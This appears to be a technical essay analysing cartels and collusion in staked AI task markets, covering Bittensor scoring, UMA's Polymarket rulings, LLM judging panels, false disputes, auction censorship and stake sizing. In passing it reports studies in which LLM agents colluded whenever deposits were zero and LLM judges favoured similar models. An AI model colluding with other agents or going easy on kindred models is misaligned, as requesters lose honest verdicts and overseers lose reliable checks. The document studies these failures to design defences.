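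The attack depends on voters who hear about the offer, trust it and have no other motive. Buterin notes that the same reasoning applies to Bitcoin mining, which has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic that no attacker can be certain of winning. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a reply on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to it. The reply also mentions the remedy of paying voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people stopped trusting the verdicts. In a task market, the requester could also make a counter-offer, but a requester with $100 at stake may never learn that anyone has approached its panel.

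### How Bittensor handles colluding evaluators

Bittensor is the largest working market in which staked evaluators score AI work, and its designers expected collusion. It is a blockchain network that pays for services such as answering prompts, translation and storage in its own token, TAO. Each service has its own market, called a subnet. Evaluators ("validators") test the workers ("miners") and divide a fixed total of points among them. The network distributes newly issued TAO according to these scores. In the version that *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) studied, workers received 41%, evaluators and their backers 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%. Because the pay comes from newly issued tokens, workers can earn a living without satisfying any customers.

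Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the network combines evaluators' scores. For each worker, the network finds the stake-weighted median, which is the highest score that evaluators with at least half of the stake have given or exceeded. It lowers any score above the median to that level and leaves lower scores unchanged. Only Bittensor's central governance, not subnet owners, can adjust the 50% threshold.

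Take a subnet with one good worker and one cartel worker that does poor work. Honest evaluators give the good worker 90 points and the cartel worker 10, while cartel evaluators do the reverse.

If a cartel holds 40% of the stake and gives its own worker a score of 90, the network cuts that score to 10 because only that 40% supports it. The cartel's worker then has a weighted average of 10. The good worker's score of 90 is kept because 60% of the stake supports it, but the cartel gives that worker a 10, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10, or 58. The cartel's worker therefore gets 10/68 of the workers' pay.

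At 60% the positions reverse. The cartel's 90 stands, and the network cuts the honest evaluators' 90 for the good worker down to 10.

| | Cartel has 40% of stake | Cartel has 60% of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score allowed for the good worker | 90 | 10 |
| Highest score allowed for the cartel worker | 10 | 90 |
| Cartel worker's share of workers' pay | 15% | 85% |
| The same share if nothing were cut | 42% | 58% |
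| Cartel evaluators' share of evaluators' pay | 12% | 88% |

The last row follows from how evaluators earn money. Each evaluator builds up a claim, or bond, on the workers it scores highly and receives a share of what those workers earn. The claim is proportional to the evaluator's stake and to its scores after the cuts. At 40%, cartel evaluators hold 40% of the claims on a worker that earns little and only 7% of the claims on the one that earns most. These figures use Bittensor's default penalty and leave out a rule that phases claims in gradually. Bittensor calls this slashing, but under its formulas the evaluator loses future income and keeps its deposit. At 60%, honest evaluators suffer the same loss even though their scores were accurate.

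The 50% boundary is less sharp in practice because honest evaluators of subjective work disagree, and a cartel's inflated scores are harder to pick out when everyone's scores vary. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them evaluators, to find how much of the useful work honest workers had to supply for a 60% honest majority to keep its share of the stake. They had to supply 60% when evaluators agreed perfectly, but 73% when the evaluators' scores had a standard deviation of 40% of the average. Bittensor concludes that with that much variation, an attacker with 40% of the stake and 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time, because its earnings add to its stake. According to the paper, real deviations are typically between 20% and 40%.

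### Evaluators who copy

The rules reward an evaluator for matching the others' scores, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the scores they have published, without testing any agents. An evaluator that copies isn't colluding, but it can give a cartel a majority that the cartel's own stake is too small to secure.

Suppose a cartel has 30% of the stake, copiers have 45%, and evaluators that actually test the work have 25%. A cartel worker does good work for a while and earns a score of 90, then switches to junk. The evaluators that test the junk lower their score to 10. The cartel still gives it 90, and so do the copiers, which repeat the last consensus. The score stays at 90 because 75% of the stake supports it. If copiers held more than half of the stake, the score would stay at 90 even without a cartel.

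Bittensor has tried to make copying less profitable through commit–reveal, in which evaluators submit sealed scores and open them later, so that copiers have only old scores to copy. Old scores are still good enough when workers' quality rarely changes. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* describes another feature, meant to tie evaluators' income more closely to the performance of the workers they back and to help those who spot promising workers early, which copiers can't do.

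### Who holds Bittensor's stake?

Because the outcome depends on who holds a majority of the stake, Lui and Sun measured how stake was distributed. They used daily records from all 64 subnets between 20 March 2023 and 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% held 90%. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they had some interest in finding fault, but anyone can check their data against the public source.

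The percentages are less alarming than they look. Most wallets belong to workers, who don't need a large stake, so a small fraction of all wallets would hold most of the stake under almost any arrangement. Even among evaluators alone, though, stake is very concentrated, with the richest 1% holding 66% of it in the median subnet. One owner may also have several wallets, which would make control even more concentrated than these figures show. But an evaluator's stake can include tokens delegated by other people, who could withdraw them if they noticed it cheating.

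Lui and Sun also report that workers' rewards correlated more strongly with stake (between 0.5 and 0.8 in most subnets) than with performance (between 0.1 and 0.3). This is weaker evidence of bad judging than it appears, because they measure performance by the network's own "trust" score. Bittensor's formula defines trust as the share of a worker's points that remains after the cuts. If every evaluator agrees that a worker is terrible and gives it one point, nothing gets cut, and the worker has perfect trust and almost no pay. A weak correlation between trust and reward could therefore appear in a market that judged every worker correctly.

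The link with stake may also arise because rewards add to a worker's stake, so workers who have earned a lot will tend to have a lot staked. The formula for workers' pay does not depend on their own stake.

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which in their data raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. The owner of a large wallet could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among several wallets.

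On 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end, an upgrade called Dynamic TAO began setting each subnet's share of new tokens by a valuation based on stake, rather than by a central body's decision. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to affect concentration and left the later data out. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer scoring version that changes how evaluators build up their claims on workers. According to Bittensor's current documentation, the network still cuts scores to the stake-weighted median, so the arithmetic of a 60% cartel is much the same. However, the 2025 figures don't show how close anyone is to having 60% today.

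### A contested ruling on Polymarket

UMA, a dispute service that runs on a blockchain, shows how staked evaluators behave when they can also bet on the result. Its biggest customer is Polymarket, where people bet on events. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within a set period. A dispute can lead to a vote among people who have staked UMA tokens, and those who staked more have a larger vote. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, when the system launched in 2023, stakers who chose the losing answer or didn't vote lost 0.1% of their stake per vote, and the winners shared the proceeds.

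Few proposals are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports about 1.5% for UMA as a whole. These low rates could mean that nearly all proposals are right, or that nobody looks closely at most of them.

In March 2025, UMA's voters ruled on a Polymarket bet about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the market's implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that it paid out on "yes" although the two governments had announced no agreement. Many users accused a large token holder of manipulating the vote. Polymarket conceded that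 the market had resolved too early but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

The holder under suspicion had staked about 1.3 million tokens, which made it one of the five largest voters. Each UMA vote requires at least five million tokens in total, so this holder had at most about a quarter of them, and others must have voted the same way. They may have had bets of their own. They may also have honestly believed that a deal was practically announced, since the rules in *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April* counted an announced deal even if it had not yet taken effect.

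UMA's voters may instead have followed a large token holder. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralised prediction markets, says that rational voters try to join the majority and may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder visibly backs something else. UMA's voters submit sealed votes, but they discuss disputes beforehand on the chat service Discord, where anyone can announce a position. Paying voters for matching the majority would then produce a wrong ruling without a bribe or a secret agreement. The public record doesn't show which of these happened.

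Later data show how easily a group could form. At the time of *SoK*, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%. A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, reprinted in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. UMA does not forbid this. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said he had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money.

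One voter who routinely bet on the disputes he judged told the Journal that neutral voters spend "five minutes max" on research, whereas a bet gives him a reason to find the right answer. He has a point about effort, but once he has bet on an answer, he has a financial reason to want it to win, whether or not it is right. Conflicts of interest arose in one dispute out of five, but the Journal's analysis does not give the number of rulings they changed.

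UMA has since raised the share of all staked tokens that must support a ruling from 50% to 65%, and a vote that falls short goes to another round. This makes it harder to force a wrong answer through, but it also lets holders of just over a third of the stake block a correct one.

### Panels of language models

GenLayer, a blockchain built for contracts that need judgement, uses language models to settle disputes of this kind. Each of its validators stakes tokens and runs a model. For every decision, the network picks a small panel of validators. One member proposes an answer, and the others vote on whether it is acceptable. Anyone who objects can post a bond and appeal to a larger panel.

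Appealing to a larger panel helps when colluders are a minority of the pool. If 30 of 100 agents collude, they have a 15.8% chance of holding a majority on a randomly drawn panel of five, and a 6.6% chance on a panel of eleven. If 60 collude, the larger panel raises their chance from 69% to 77%. Someone also has to notice the bad decision and pay for the appeal.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested how such panels might rule on UMA's cases. Five models with web access judged 259 disputed Polymarket markets, three times each. The share of cases in which each model's majority answer matched UMA's ruling ranged from 71% for a search version of GPT-4o to 90% for DeepSeek V3.1. Only the prompt restricted the models to information from before the ruling, so they may have seen some later reports. Agreement with UMA also isn't the same as accuracy,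 since a model that matched every ruling would reproduce the bad ones too.

Asking the same model again adds very little. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases, yet its answer differed from UMA's in 28 markets. Its answers varied between runs in only ten markets, so in at least 18 of those 28, all three runs differed from UMA. If UMA was right in any of these markets, a panel of three Qwen evaluators would have been unanimously wrong there.

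### When evaluators share a mistake

The usual argument for panels assumes that members make independent mistakes. Suppose there is no cartel, and each of five evaluators accepts a flawed report 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of them accept it less than 1% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, the panel accepts it 10% of the time, as a single evaluator would. A worker that finds the blind spot can exploit it on every job.

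Evaluators that run on different models can still approve the same poor work, because their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither. A market that admits only the best evaluators may therefore get less independence than its designers expect. Some overlap is inevitable because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, but it still makes a panel of evaluators less reliable.

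Agents may also favour one another's work because they are built on similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. In a task market, evaluators and workers built on the same model might approve each other's work without colluding, yet their record on the blockchain would look like a cartel's.

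The payment rules described above can't separate the two either. Five copies of a model that prefers longer reports will agree with one another on each report and give different reports different verdicts, which is the pattern Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards.

An investigator could distinguish collusion from a shared blind spot or a preference for a certain style by submitting the same flawed report twice, once from a suspected member's address and once from a new one. Evaluators that share a blind spot or like the style should accept both, because the text is the same, while colluding evaluators should accept only the first. The test needs some disguise, since evaluators will notice an exact copy, and it needs repeating, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. Even then, a cartel could pass by approving outsiders' poor work along with its own, and requesters would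 pay for both.

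## How can a cartel shut rivals out?

A cartel of workers can keep its prices high only if outsiders don't win the jobs. Any newcomer can undercut it, so the cartel has reason to drive newcomers away. It can do so through ratings, evaluators, disputes, its own hiring decisions, or the blockchain that records the bids.

### Bad ratings

A cartel can shut out a rival by giving it bad ratings, even if the cartel holds no position in the market. In the ERC-8004 registry, one extreme rating can ruin a plain average for less than six cents. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 gives a good worker little protection. If requesters hire only agents that score at least 90, two zeros would disqualify a worker with 20 ratings that average 95. Submitting both zeros on Base would cost about half a cent.

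A bad rating can be traced in the same way as a fake good one, through the rater's address and, often, the account that funded that address. The victim can reply publicly, but the reply doesn't change the score.

The registries contain many low ratings, but it is hard to tell which are attacks. Xiong and colleagues found 2,946 ratings on Base labelled "trade", all of them 0, and 957 labelled "miner-vouch", all of them 1. These look like answers to yes-or-no questions, but they would sharply lower an agent's score if a service averaged them with ratings out of 100. Burying a rival under low ratings is clearly cheap, and the flagged accounts on BNB Smart Chain did lower scores on balance. However, nobody has shown that they or anyone else meant to shut out a rival.

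### Refusing good work

A cartel can get a rival's good work refused only if one of its members is the sole evaluator or its members hold a majority on the panel. In the earlier example, 30 colluders in a pool of 100 have a majority on 15.8% of panels. If they refuse all outsiders' work on those panels and honest evaluators make no mistakes, an outsider's good work earns $24 on average instead of $40. With 45 colluders, the cartel controls 40.5% of panels, and outsiders who work honestly lose money on average.

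Stakes can make this worse. If the market also confiscates the worker's $200 stake whenever a panel refuses the work, 29 colluders are enough to make honest work unprofitable.

Refusing good work costs the cartel little if evaluators receive a fixed fee. If the market pays them for agreeing with the majority, members lose money only when they are outvoted, and they can avoid that by refusing good work only when they know they hold a majority. On Bittensor, a minority cartel can lower a rival's score, but its evaluators lose most of their pay, as in the earlier example.

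Where individual verdicts are public, an evaluator that refuses one group's work far more often than its colleagues do will eventually stand out, but the group's work might really be worse. The two-address test from the previous section could settle the question if it used good work instead of flawed work. The rules of ERC-8183 permit unjust refusals, but none of the field studies described so far used this test, so there is no evidence of how often they happen.

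### False disputes and the griefing ratio

Some proposed markets, such as AgentChain, let any observer dispute a result, so a cartel needs only the deposit to dispute a rival's work. Even if the rival wins, the dispute can tie up its payment and stake for days.

The griefing ratio measures how efficiently an attacker can hurt someone in this way:

griefing ratio = victim's loss / attacker's cost.

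Suppose a cartel member puts down a $20 deposit to dispute good work, which freezes the worker's $200 stake for a week. The worker could have used that stake to take two more jobs at a profit of $40 each. If the panel clears the worker, the cartel loses $20 and the worker has still lost $80 in profit, so the griefing ratio (the victim's loss divided by the attacker's) is 4.

The ratio rises if the cartel has members among the evaluators who decide the dispute. When the cartel wins, the worker also loses its $100 payment and its $200 stake. Some markets might reward successful challengers with part of the confiscated stake, which would reduce the cartel's cost further.

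| Who decides the dispute | Worker's average loss | Cartel's average cost | Griefing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest evaluators | $80 | $20 | 4 |
| Five drawn from a pool with 30 colluders | $127 | $17 | 7.6 |
| The same, and a winning challenger gets half the stake | $127 | $1 | Over 100 |

With 31 colluders instead of 30, the cartel in the last row would make a small profit on false disputes, even without counting the value of getting rid of a rival.

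A market can lower the ratio by giving the challenger's forfeited deposit to the worker, but in the first row this only reduces it from 4 to 3. Raising the deposit to $80 would reduce it to 1 even without compensating the worker, but a requester who had received junk would then have to risk $80 to complain about a $100 job. Even a ratio of 1 may not deter a cartel that expects to charge more once the rival has left.

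Disputes are public, but a cartel can file each one from a new account, so a run of failed disputes against the same worker is better evidence of collusion than any challenger's record. Few task markets seem to use staked disputes, so false disputes are a known weakness of the designs but not yet a documented practice.

### Refusing to deal

A cartel that posts jobs or subcontracts them can also refuse to hire outsiders. This hurts them only if the cartel does a large share of the hiring. If it posts 20 of every 100 jobs, outsiders lose at most a fifth of their work.

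A cartel may lose nothing by boycotting outsiders. If an outsider offers to do a job for $90 and a member can do it at a cost of $60, the cartel saves $30 by giving the job to its member. The recorded price doesn't affect this saving, because the payment stays within the group. The boycott becomes expensive when outsiders can do the work better or more cheaply than members.

Newcomers are the most exposed, because payment-based scoring like that of Ramji and colleagues gives them no score until a suitable buyer hires them. If most such buyers belong to the cartel, a newcomer may never get a first job.

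Cartel members can boycott outsiders by never offering them jobs, which leaves no record of a refusal. Investigators could show that a group buys only from its own members, but that wouldn't prove a boycott, because honest businesses also stick to suppliers they trust. For now, registered agents seem to do too little business with each other for a boycott to matter much.

### Keeping bids off the blockchain

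If an auction runs on a blockchain, a cartel can exclude a rival's bid before the auction contract receives it. Each bid is a transaction that first waits in the mempool, a public pool of transactions not yet on the blockchain. Ethereum can add a new block every 12 seconds. For each block, the network picks a proposer from its validators, the computers that maintain the blockchain (they have no role in judging tasks). The proposer decides which waiting transactions to include and collects the tip attached to each one. Most proposers use software called MEV-Boost to sell this decision to specialised firms called builders.

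Blockchains usually guarantee that a valid transaction will be included eventually. That may be good enough for a payment, but a bid is worthless after the deadline. An auction that closes within a few blocks is vulnerable because a cartel has to influence only a few proposers. It can bribe them to leave out its rivals' bids or buy the right to build the blocks itself.

Fox, Pai and Resnick (2023), in *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions*, calculated how much a cartel must pay to keep a rival's transaction out of a blockchain. To keep a transaction with a tip of *t* out of one block, the cartel must pay the proposer at least *t*, because the proposer gives up the tip. To keep it out of *k* blocks with different proposers, the cartel must pay *kt*, because each proposer could have included the transaction and taken the tip.

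Suppose nine rivals bid for a job and each offers a $1 tip. Each proposer could earn $9 by including all nine bids, so the cartel has to pay each proposer about $9 to leave them out. If the auction lasts five blocks, or one minute, the bribes total 9 × 5 × $1, or $45. In the earlier bidding example, a worker with no competitors could charge $110 for a job that cost it $60 to do. The bribes would leave it only $5 of its $50 profit, but they would cost no more if the auction covered fifty jobs. If each tip were one cent, the bribes would total 45 cents.

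Fox and colleagues show why rivals may not raise their tips enough to avoid being shut out. They model a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One bidder sees everyone else's tips and can then bribe the proposer to exclude their bids. Suppose there is one honest rival, and each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The honest bidder does best by tipping half of its valuation. If it values the item at $80, it tips $40, and the briber excludes it whenever the briber's own valuation is at least $40. Across all possible valuations, the briber wins three-quarters of the time. The seller gets nothing, compared with an average of $33 in a fair auction.

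Adding honest bidders makes the problem worse. A larger tip makes it more expensive to exclude everyone's bids, but the bidder who pays it benefits only by winning the auction. Each bidder therefore tips less, and in a large enough group the total falls too. Sealing the bids doesn't solve the problem, because the tips are public. In the two-bidder example, the briber can infer from a $40 tip that its rival values the item at $80. Workers bidding for a job face much the same choice about tips, although they are selling instead of buying.

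*Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach et al., 2026) describes a way to exclude late bids without paying another proposer. A cartel that controls the last proposer before the deadline can place its own bid in the previous block and then produce no final block.

The blockchain doesn't record bids that never made it into a block, and bribes can be private. To prove exclusion, an investigator would need mempool logs showing that proposers left out pending bids with adequate tips.

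### Making exclusion more expensive

The simplest defence is to keep the auction open longer. If it stays open for an hour, the cartel has to keep nine bids with $1 tips out of 300 blocks, which would cost $2,700. Fox and colleagues find that extra blocks restore a fair outcome only if there are more blocks than bidders. Longer auctions are awkward for financial trades because prices can change within seconds, but the delay is acceptable for many task auctions.

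These calculations assume that every block has a different proposer. If one firm built all 300 blocks, it could collect each tip only once, so it would give up only $9 by excluding the nine bids from all of them. Fox and colleagues note that a small group of proposers produces most blocks on major blockchains, which makes long auctions less safe than calculated.

Fox and colleagues also propose giving each block several proposers and letting bidders offer conditional tips. A bidder promises a small tip *t* to each proposer if more than one includes its bid, and a large tip *T* if only one does. A proposer that expects the others to take bribes can earn *T* by including the bid. To keep the bid out, the cartel therefore has to pay each of the *k* proposers at least *T*, or at least *kT* in total.

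For instance, suppose there are five proposers and each bidder offers 10 cents or $20 on these terms. If all five proposers include a bid, the bidder pays 50 cents. To exclude nine bids, the cartel has to pay each proposer $180 (9 × $20), or $900 in total.

| Auction | Proposers to bribe | Cost of excluding nine bids |
|---|---|---|
| One block, $1 tips | One | $9 |
| Five blocks, $1 tips | Five, in turn | $45 |
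| One hour, $1 tips | 300, in turn | $2,700 |
| One block, conditional tips of up to $20 | Five, at once | $900 |

In Fox and colleagues' model, two proposers are enough to restore the result of an ordinary auction, and the tips no longer reveal the bids. But the proposers have to act separately, and the blockchain needs new rules for ordering transactions from several sources.

Short deadlines are also dangerous in disputes. If a worker has five blocks to answer a challenge and offers a $1 tip, a cartel could keep the answer out of all five for $5 and win by default. Fox and colleagues point to optimistic rollups, which process Ethereum transactions elsewhere and let anyone challenge the results. Rollups commonly allow about a week for challenges so that an attacker can't simply block them. A task market that copied this rule would protect honest answers but freeze the worker's stake for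 longer, which would raise the griefing ratio.

### Exclusion and forced inclusion on Ethereum

Large-scale exclusion has happened on Ethereum, though for a different reason. After the United States imposed sanctions on some addresses, some builders left out transactions involving those addresses. Relays pass blocks from builders to proposers. According to the software company Ethernal, which cites the tracking site mevwatch.info, more than 70% of blocks at the peak came through relays that censored transactions.

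This figure counts blocks, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the affected transactions failed. If each block had a 70% chance of excluding a transaction, the transaction would miss five blocks in a row about 17% of the time and ten in a row about 3% of the time. Most such transactions would get in within a minute or two, but some would miss a one-minute auction. The episode shows that the firms that choose transactions do exclude some of them. It isn't evidence that anyone has paid for such exclusion to win a task, though that is possible.

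The main proposal for preventing exclusion is *EIP-7805* (Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024), or FOCIL. For each block, the network would select a committee of 16 validators, and each would publish a list of pending transactions it had seen. Other validators would refuse to vote for a block that left out a valid transaction from these lists, unless the block was full. One honest committee member would be enough to get a bid onto a list. Earlier designs relied on a single proposer's list, and Ethernal points out that a cartel could defeat them by bribing one validator per block.

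Committee members would receive no payment for listing transactions, so a selfish member might accept a very small bribe. The protection comes from the number of validators a cartel would have to bribe. Suppose 10% of validators would refuse any bribe. At present, a cartel that needs five proposers in a row would find all five willing 59% of the time. Under EIP-7805, it would need the proposer and all 16 committee members for each of the five blocks, or 85 validators, and would find them all willing about once in 8,000 attempts.

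A builder could still fill a block with other transactions to leave no room for a rival's bid, though it would have to find or pay for enough of them. Proposers could also read open bids and then submit better ones. Alpos and colleagues therefore combine forced inclusion with hidden bids. Bidders send sealed bids to a committee that certifies when each one arrived, and they lose a deposit if they later refuse to reveal their bids. Only the winning bid goes on the blockchain, so losers pay no transaction fees. The scheme needs an honest majority on the committee and an inclusion rule like the one in EIP-7805.

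Ethereum came close to adopting that rule. In February 2026, developers scheduled it for an upgrade called Hegotá, according to Peaster's *Ethereum Is Getting a Censorship Shield with EIP-7805* (2026). Ethereum's *focil-devnet-0 spec* set 31 August as the target date for a first test network. The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) reported that the Ethereum Foundation still rated the proposal "must-ship" in September. On 3 December, its backers withdrew it from Hegotá to free up time for protecting Ethereum against quantum computers and AI. Julian Ma, one of its designers, confirmed the withdrawal in The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026). For now, task markets that hold auctions on Ethereum have to rely on longer deadlines and larger tips.

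## When does stake deter a cartel, and when does it fail?

A stake deters a cartel if the cartel expects to lose more through detection than it gains by cheating. The required stake is easy to calculate once the chance of detection is known. Estimating that chance is harder, because colluders can lower it and the only auditors available are often other staked evaluators.

### How much stake is enough

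It is simplest to treat the cartel as one purse, so that payments among members cancel out. In the earlier example, an honest job earns the purse $40 and approved junk earns it $95, a difference of $55. Suppose somebody outside the cartel audits finished work and exposes any given piece of junk with probability *q*. The cartel then loses the $100 payment and *S* dollars of stake, so junk earns it

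95 − *q*(100 + *S*)

on average. Cheating stops paying when this falls to $40 or less, which happens when

*S* ≥ 55/*q* − 100.

Deterring the cartel requires $175 of stake if audits expose 20% of junk, $1,000 if they expose 5%, and $5,400 if they expose 1%.

Deterrence also depends on whom the market punishes. If the market slashes only the worker's $200 stake, audits have to expose 18.3% of junk to deter the cartel. If it also slashes three colluding evaluators who approved the junk, the cartel has $800 to lose, and exposing 6.1% is enough.

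Audits and stakes both cost money. The table assumes that an auditor redoes the job for $60 and always recognises junk, and that capital costs 10% a year.

| Stake the cartel would lose | Share of junk that audits must expose | Cost of audits per job | Cost of locking that stake for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | $33.00 | None |
| $200 (worker) | 18.3% | $11.00 | $0.38 |
| $800 (worker and three evaluators) | 6.1% | $3.67 | $1.54 |
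| $5,400 | 1% | $0.60 | $10.38 |

The sum of the two costs is lowest, at just under $5 per job, when the stake is about $1,200. Gatta and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which stronger staking may reduce the temptation to cheat but makes honest operation more expensive.

Language-model agents seem to respond to deposits. The agents Liu and colleagues tested always colluded when the deposit was zero, and colluded much less often as it rose.

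The formula assumes that the market can still recover the payment. Under ERC-8183 the contract pays the worker as soon as the evaluator accepts, so the market can take only the stake after a later audit. The required stake is then 55/*q*, which is always $100 more than the formula gives. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for catching false records in supply chains, recommends sizing stakes this way wherever the system can't claw back the gain. The stake also has to stay locked until the audit is over. If an audit takes two weeks and members can withdraw after one, they can remove their stake before the market can take it.

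A larger cartel has more stake at risk, but its junk work may be harder to expose. Suppose audits would expose 20% of a lone worker's junk. The worker's $200 stake is then enough to deter cheating. If three evaluators join the worker and vouch for the junk, audits might expose only 5% of it. The cartel has $800 at stake, but deterring it would take $1,000. *ECO/CPO-DAG* acknowledges this problem and relies on at least one honest observer to limit it.

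Some of the auditors may belong to the cartel too. If the market picks auditors at random and 30% of them collude, it has to audit more often to get the same effect. The 18.3% for a worker's stake alone rises to 26.2%. *Proof of Sampling* (2024), a protocol for checking computations such as the output of machine-learning models, has a condition of the same form. It requires an audit probability above

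*C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)),

where *C* is the cost of the computation, *R* the reward and *S* the stake. In the example, *C* is the $55 that the worker saves and *r* is the 30% of auditors who collude.

### The cost to honest agents

Audits sometimes fail honest providers. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) accounts for this in its model of networks whose members supply services such as data storage. To deter cheating in the model, the penalty must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the detection gap, which is the chance that a cheat fails the audit minus the chance that an honest provider does. The penalty can combine slashing with the loss of future income from a lower reputation.

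Suppose audits reject 20% of junk and 5% of good work. The gap is 15 percentage points, so the penalty must be $55/0.15, or about $367. The lost payment accounts for $100 of that, so the stake must be $267 instead of $175. An honest worker also pays this penalty on 5% of its jobs, which costs it about $18 per job on average, nearly half of its $40 profit.

If audits are too inaccurate, no stake can deter junk without making honest work unprofitable. Let *e* be the chance that an audit fails good work. A penalty just large enough to deter junk costs an honest worker an average of $55*e*/(*q* − *e*) per job. The worker keeps some profit only if this is below $40, so *q* must be at least about 2.4 times *e*.

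When the gap is zero, Qazi proves that no penalty based on a pass-or-fail result can deter cheating. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, reach a similar result for payments to landowners who store carbon in soil. Drying the soil made seven of the eight measurement models they calibrated read too high. If every model reacts by the same amount, dried soil looks exactly like soil with more carbon. A rule that relies on the readings alone can then deter the fraud only by paying honest owners of richer soil less. The paper's remedy is to use models that react by different amounts, but its guarantee doesn't cover reporters who collude. A task market has the same problem when all its evaluators overlook the same flaw, because the chance of detection is then zero whatever the size of the stake.

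Honest agents can also lose their stakes through carelessness. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) note in *Too Late to Slash* that operational errors, such as running several copies of the software with the same key, are a common cause of slashing among the computers that maintain blockchains.

Large stakes also exclude agents with little money. An honest worker would have to complete 135 jobs to earn $5,400, so a newcomer may not be able to post that much, though a cartel that has been selling junk for months probably can.

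### Keeping the panel secret

A stake deters a worker much more effectively if the worker doesn't know who will judge its work. Suppose the market slashes the worker's $200 whenever a panel refuses its result, and 30 of the 100 evaluators collude. The cartel then has a 15.8% chance of a majority. A worker that submits junk before the draw earns $95 if its partners control the panel. Otherwise it loses its stake and the $5 it spent on the junk. Its average result is

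0.158 × 95 − 0.842 × 205,

a loss of about $158. This doesn't require any outside audit, provided that the honest evaluators recognise junk. With these stakes, blind cheating beats honest work only if the cartel has at least 69 of the 100 evaluators. Without stakes it needed 48.

A worker that knows who is on the panel before deciding whether to cheat can avoid almost all of this risk by cheating only when the cartel has a majority. The panel then never rejects its junk work, so the worker can lose its stake only through an outside audit.

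Drawing the panel after the work arrives prevents this only if nobody can predict or influence the draw. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) describes selection by a verifiable random function, which produces unpredictable numbers that anyone can check afterwards. Even so, *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that an attacker could see a pending transaction that assigns an evaluator and get its own evaluator in first.

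Sealed submissions create another loophole. A worker might commit to junk under seal, see that the panel is honest, and never open the submission. The market can close it by treating an unopened submission as a refusal and taking the worker's stake.

Slashing workers after every refusal also punishes honest ones. If each honest evaluator mistakenly refuses good work 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a panel of five refuses it about 0.9% of the time. That costs an honest worker $2.57 per job in lost payments and stake, which it can probably afford. Deliberate refusals are much more dangerous. As calculated earlier, 29 colluding evaluators are enough to make honest work unprofitable for outsiders under this rule.

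### One deposit behind many jobs

In the calculations so far, each job has its own stake, but an agent that works on many jobs at once may have only one deposit behind all of them. Suppose a cartel with $800 at risk sells junk on 50 jobs at once, and an investigation exposes the whole scheme with probability *q*. The cartel gains 50 × $55, or $2,750, by cheating. If caught, it loses fifty payments but only one set of stakes, a total of $5,800. To deter the cartel, *q* must now be at least 47%, compared with 6.1% for a single job. Without any stake it would have to be 55%, so the deposit has lost most of its effect.

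Auditing each job separately hardly helps. The cartel loses the $800 the first time an audit succeeds, and after that it risks only its payments. Each audit then has to expose junk 39% of the time to deter the cartel.

To keep the figure at 6.1%, the cartel would have to lock up $40,000, or $800 per job. A market could instead limit how many jobs an agent has open at once. If investigations expose 20% of junk schemes, an $800 deposit is enough for four jobs. The limit has to cover jobs in other markets too, because the same problem arises if several markets accept the same deposit as security.

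Reusing a stake also makes evaluators cheaper to bribe. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* calculates the minimum bribe when each evaluator commits a separate bond to each job. If an evaluator that gives a false approval loses its bond *b* with probability *q*, the bribe must be at least *qb*. With $200 bonds and a 20% chance of detection, that is $40 per vote. Three votes cost $120, more than the worker gains by submitting junk. If one bond covers fifty jobs and a single investigation would expose them all, the evaluator's expected loss is still $40, but for the whole batch. Three votes then cost $2.40 per job.

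An evaluator without a bond, which ERC-8183 permits, risks only its future earnings, and a newly opened account has almost none to lose.

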